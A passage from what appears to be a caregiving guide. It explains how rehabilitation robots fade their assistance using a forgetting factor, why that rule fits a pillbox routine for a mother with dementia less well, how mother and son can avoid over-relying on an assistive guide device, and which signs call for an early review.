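Help falls while he does well, rises after the bad reach in round 4, and then starts to fall again. If *f* were 1, the same errors would push help up to 80%, because help would never fall, even if he stopped making errors.

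With *f* below 1, help settles at *g* × error / (1 − *f*) if the error stays constant. If *g* is 2% per cm and *f* is 0.8, a steady error of 3 cm keeps help at 6 / 0.2, or 30%. Nobody reaches in exactly the same way twice, so help never reaches zero if the robot counts every error. In *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007) had their robot ignore variation within the normal range. A caregiver can do something similar by not treating every pause as a mistake.

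Emken and colleagues derived their version of the rule by minimizing a weighted sum of squared error and squared help. They tested it on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill, with a robot that pushed the left leg upwards to imitate an impairment and also provided the help. In their model, the person also adjusts from step to step and has their own forgetting factor. The robot's forgetting factor must be smaller than the person's so that its help fades faster than the person learns. Otherwise the person can come to rely on the help.

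When engineers added forgetting to the robot for stroke patients, so that its help faded, the patients put in more effort and their errors grew only slightly. This is good evidence that fading help can counteract slacking in arm movements. It is much less certain that the same rule would work for a pillbox.

An arm robot can measure each error in centimetres, and the next attempt follows within seconds. With *f* at 0.8 and no errors, its help halves in about three attempts. The mother fills her box once a week, so the same fading would take three weeks, during which her illness, mood or prescription could change. Her errors are also harder to recognise, and the son can't reduce a hint by 20% as the robot can reduce its help.

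The rule also uses a person's mistakes as the only sign that they need more help. That is acceptable when the mistake is a reach that misses by 6 cm, but not when it is a double dose of a blood thinner. Many people recover some movement after a stroke, but someone with dementia will probably need more help over the years. If the rule kept withdrawing help, they would have to fail repeatedly to keep the help they have.

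The most important difference is that a person's arm slacks without the person deciding that it should. If the mother asks her son to take over, she has made a choice, and the rule would treat it as something to correct. Emken and colleagues say their experiment was not rehabilitation and offer it only as a starting point.

A family can still apply the idea that help should continue only when there is a reason for it. The guide in the earlier pillbox session already goes further than the arm robots do, because it returns to the light at every compartment and carries over none of the previous help, which amounts to setting *f* at 0. That suits a woman who gets stuck only occasionally. If she needs to hear the day every time, seven rounds of waiting and hinting would be tiresome, and it would be kinder to start at the level that worked last and try a lower one once a month. The family should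 reduce help only on safe steps that she wants to keep doing herself.

### Relying on the device

The mother may need less help from her son because she gets more from the guide. Whether that matters depends partly on what happens when the guide stops working. Technical failures caused people to miss several sessions with the Co-STAR therapy robot, so a family should expect the guide to fail on some Sundays.

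The simplest precaution is to switch the guide off once a month, when she and her son both know about it, and fill in the card as usual. If she does as well without the guide, she doesn't depend on it. If she does worse than she did before it arrived, she may have lost the habit or her illness may have advanced, and reducing the help on one safe step can help to tell which. The steps, the pharmacist's list and the telephone numbers should also be on paper in the kitchen drawer. If the family decides to give up the guide, or a manufacturer or research team is going to withdraw it, they should reduce its prompts gradually over several weeks if they can, because a sudden end would take away her help and her son's instructions on the same day.

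Lasting reliance on help is sometimes acceptable. IO+'s *Deploying a care robot gives staff more room for guidance* (2026) describes Robot Maatje, which reminds adults with autism to brush their teeth or take their medication. Ellen Janssen, who studied it for three years with an autism centre in the Netherlands, found that clients' quality of life improved. A client who likes such reminders and can use the time for something else can keep them indefinitely, as he would glasses. But professional caregivers have to enter suitable tasks and wording for each client, so clients also rely on their work.

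The mother's reliance on the device is acceptable if she wants it, it lets her do more of what she cares about, and a workable substitute exists. Her reliance is harder to defend if the device has replaced a step she wanted to keep, or if one missed update from the manufacturer would leave her without her tablets.

The son can also become dependent on the guide. After three months, he may wait ten seconds because he has learnt that his mother often carries on without help, or only because the light is on. The difference shows only when the guide is off. He has learnt something if he still waits and still asks before he points, but he was only following instructions if he reaches for the box after three seconds.

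A task the guide doesn't cover, such as making tea, is a stricter test. The friend from next door could notice whether the son lets his mother find the cups. A caregiver who understands why he is waiting will probably also wait without the guide. He should also be able to ignore the guide when it is wrong, as with the tablet of a new colour.

Simply obeying the guide may be good enough for a while. His mother gets the same ten seconds either way, and an exhausted man may be glad not to have to think. But someone who only obeys will repeat the guide's mistakes and will not know what to do when it breaks. The guide's prompts to him can therefore fade as well. Once he has waited reliably for a month, the light could come on at every second compartment, and later only when he presses the button unusually early.

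### When to hold a review early

Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz suggest that robots could detect when others rush or blame a person, or deprive her of agency, and then intervene. A guide with two buttons and a light can't do that, so the people around her have to notice. Any of these signs is a reason for the mother and son to hold their next review early:

- The son has done a step marked "keep" on two Sundays in a row without her asking.
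- The average level of assistance has risen by a full level in a month, and nobody has tried lowering it.
- The box is always right and takes far less time than it used to, but nobody can say what she did.
- She used to refuse things or argue, and no longer does.
- Her own rating has dropped by two points, or she looks at her son before answering.
- She avoids the guide, hides it or unplugs it.
- The Sunday without the guide went much worse than the others.
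- The son ignores the guide most of the time, or says that he couldn't manage without it.
- He dreads Sundays.

Either of them or the friend can call the review. The mother speaks first, as they agreed, and the guide stays switched off while they talk.
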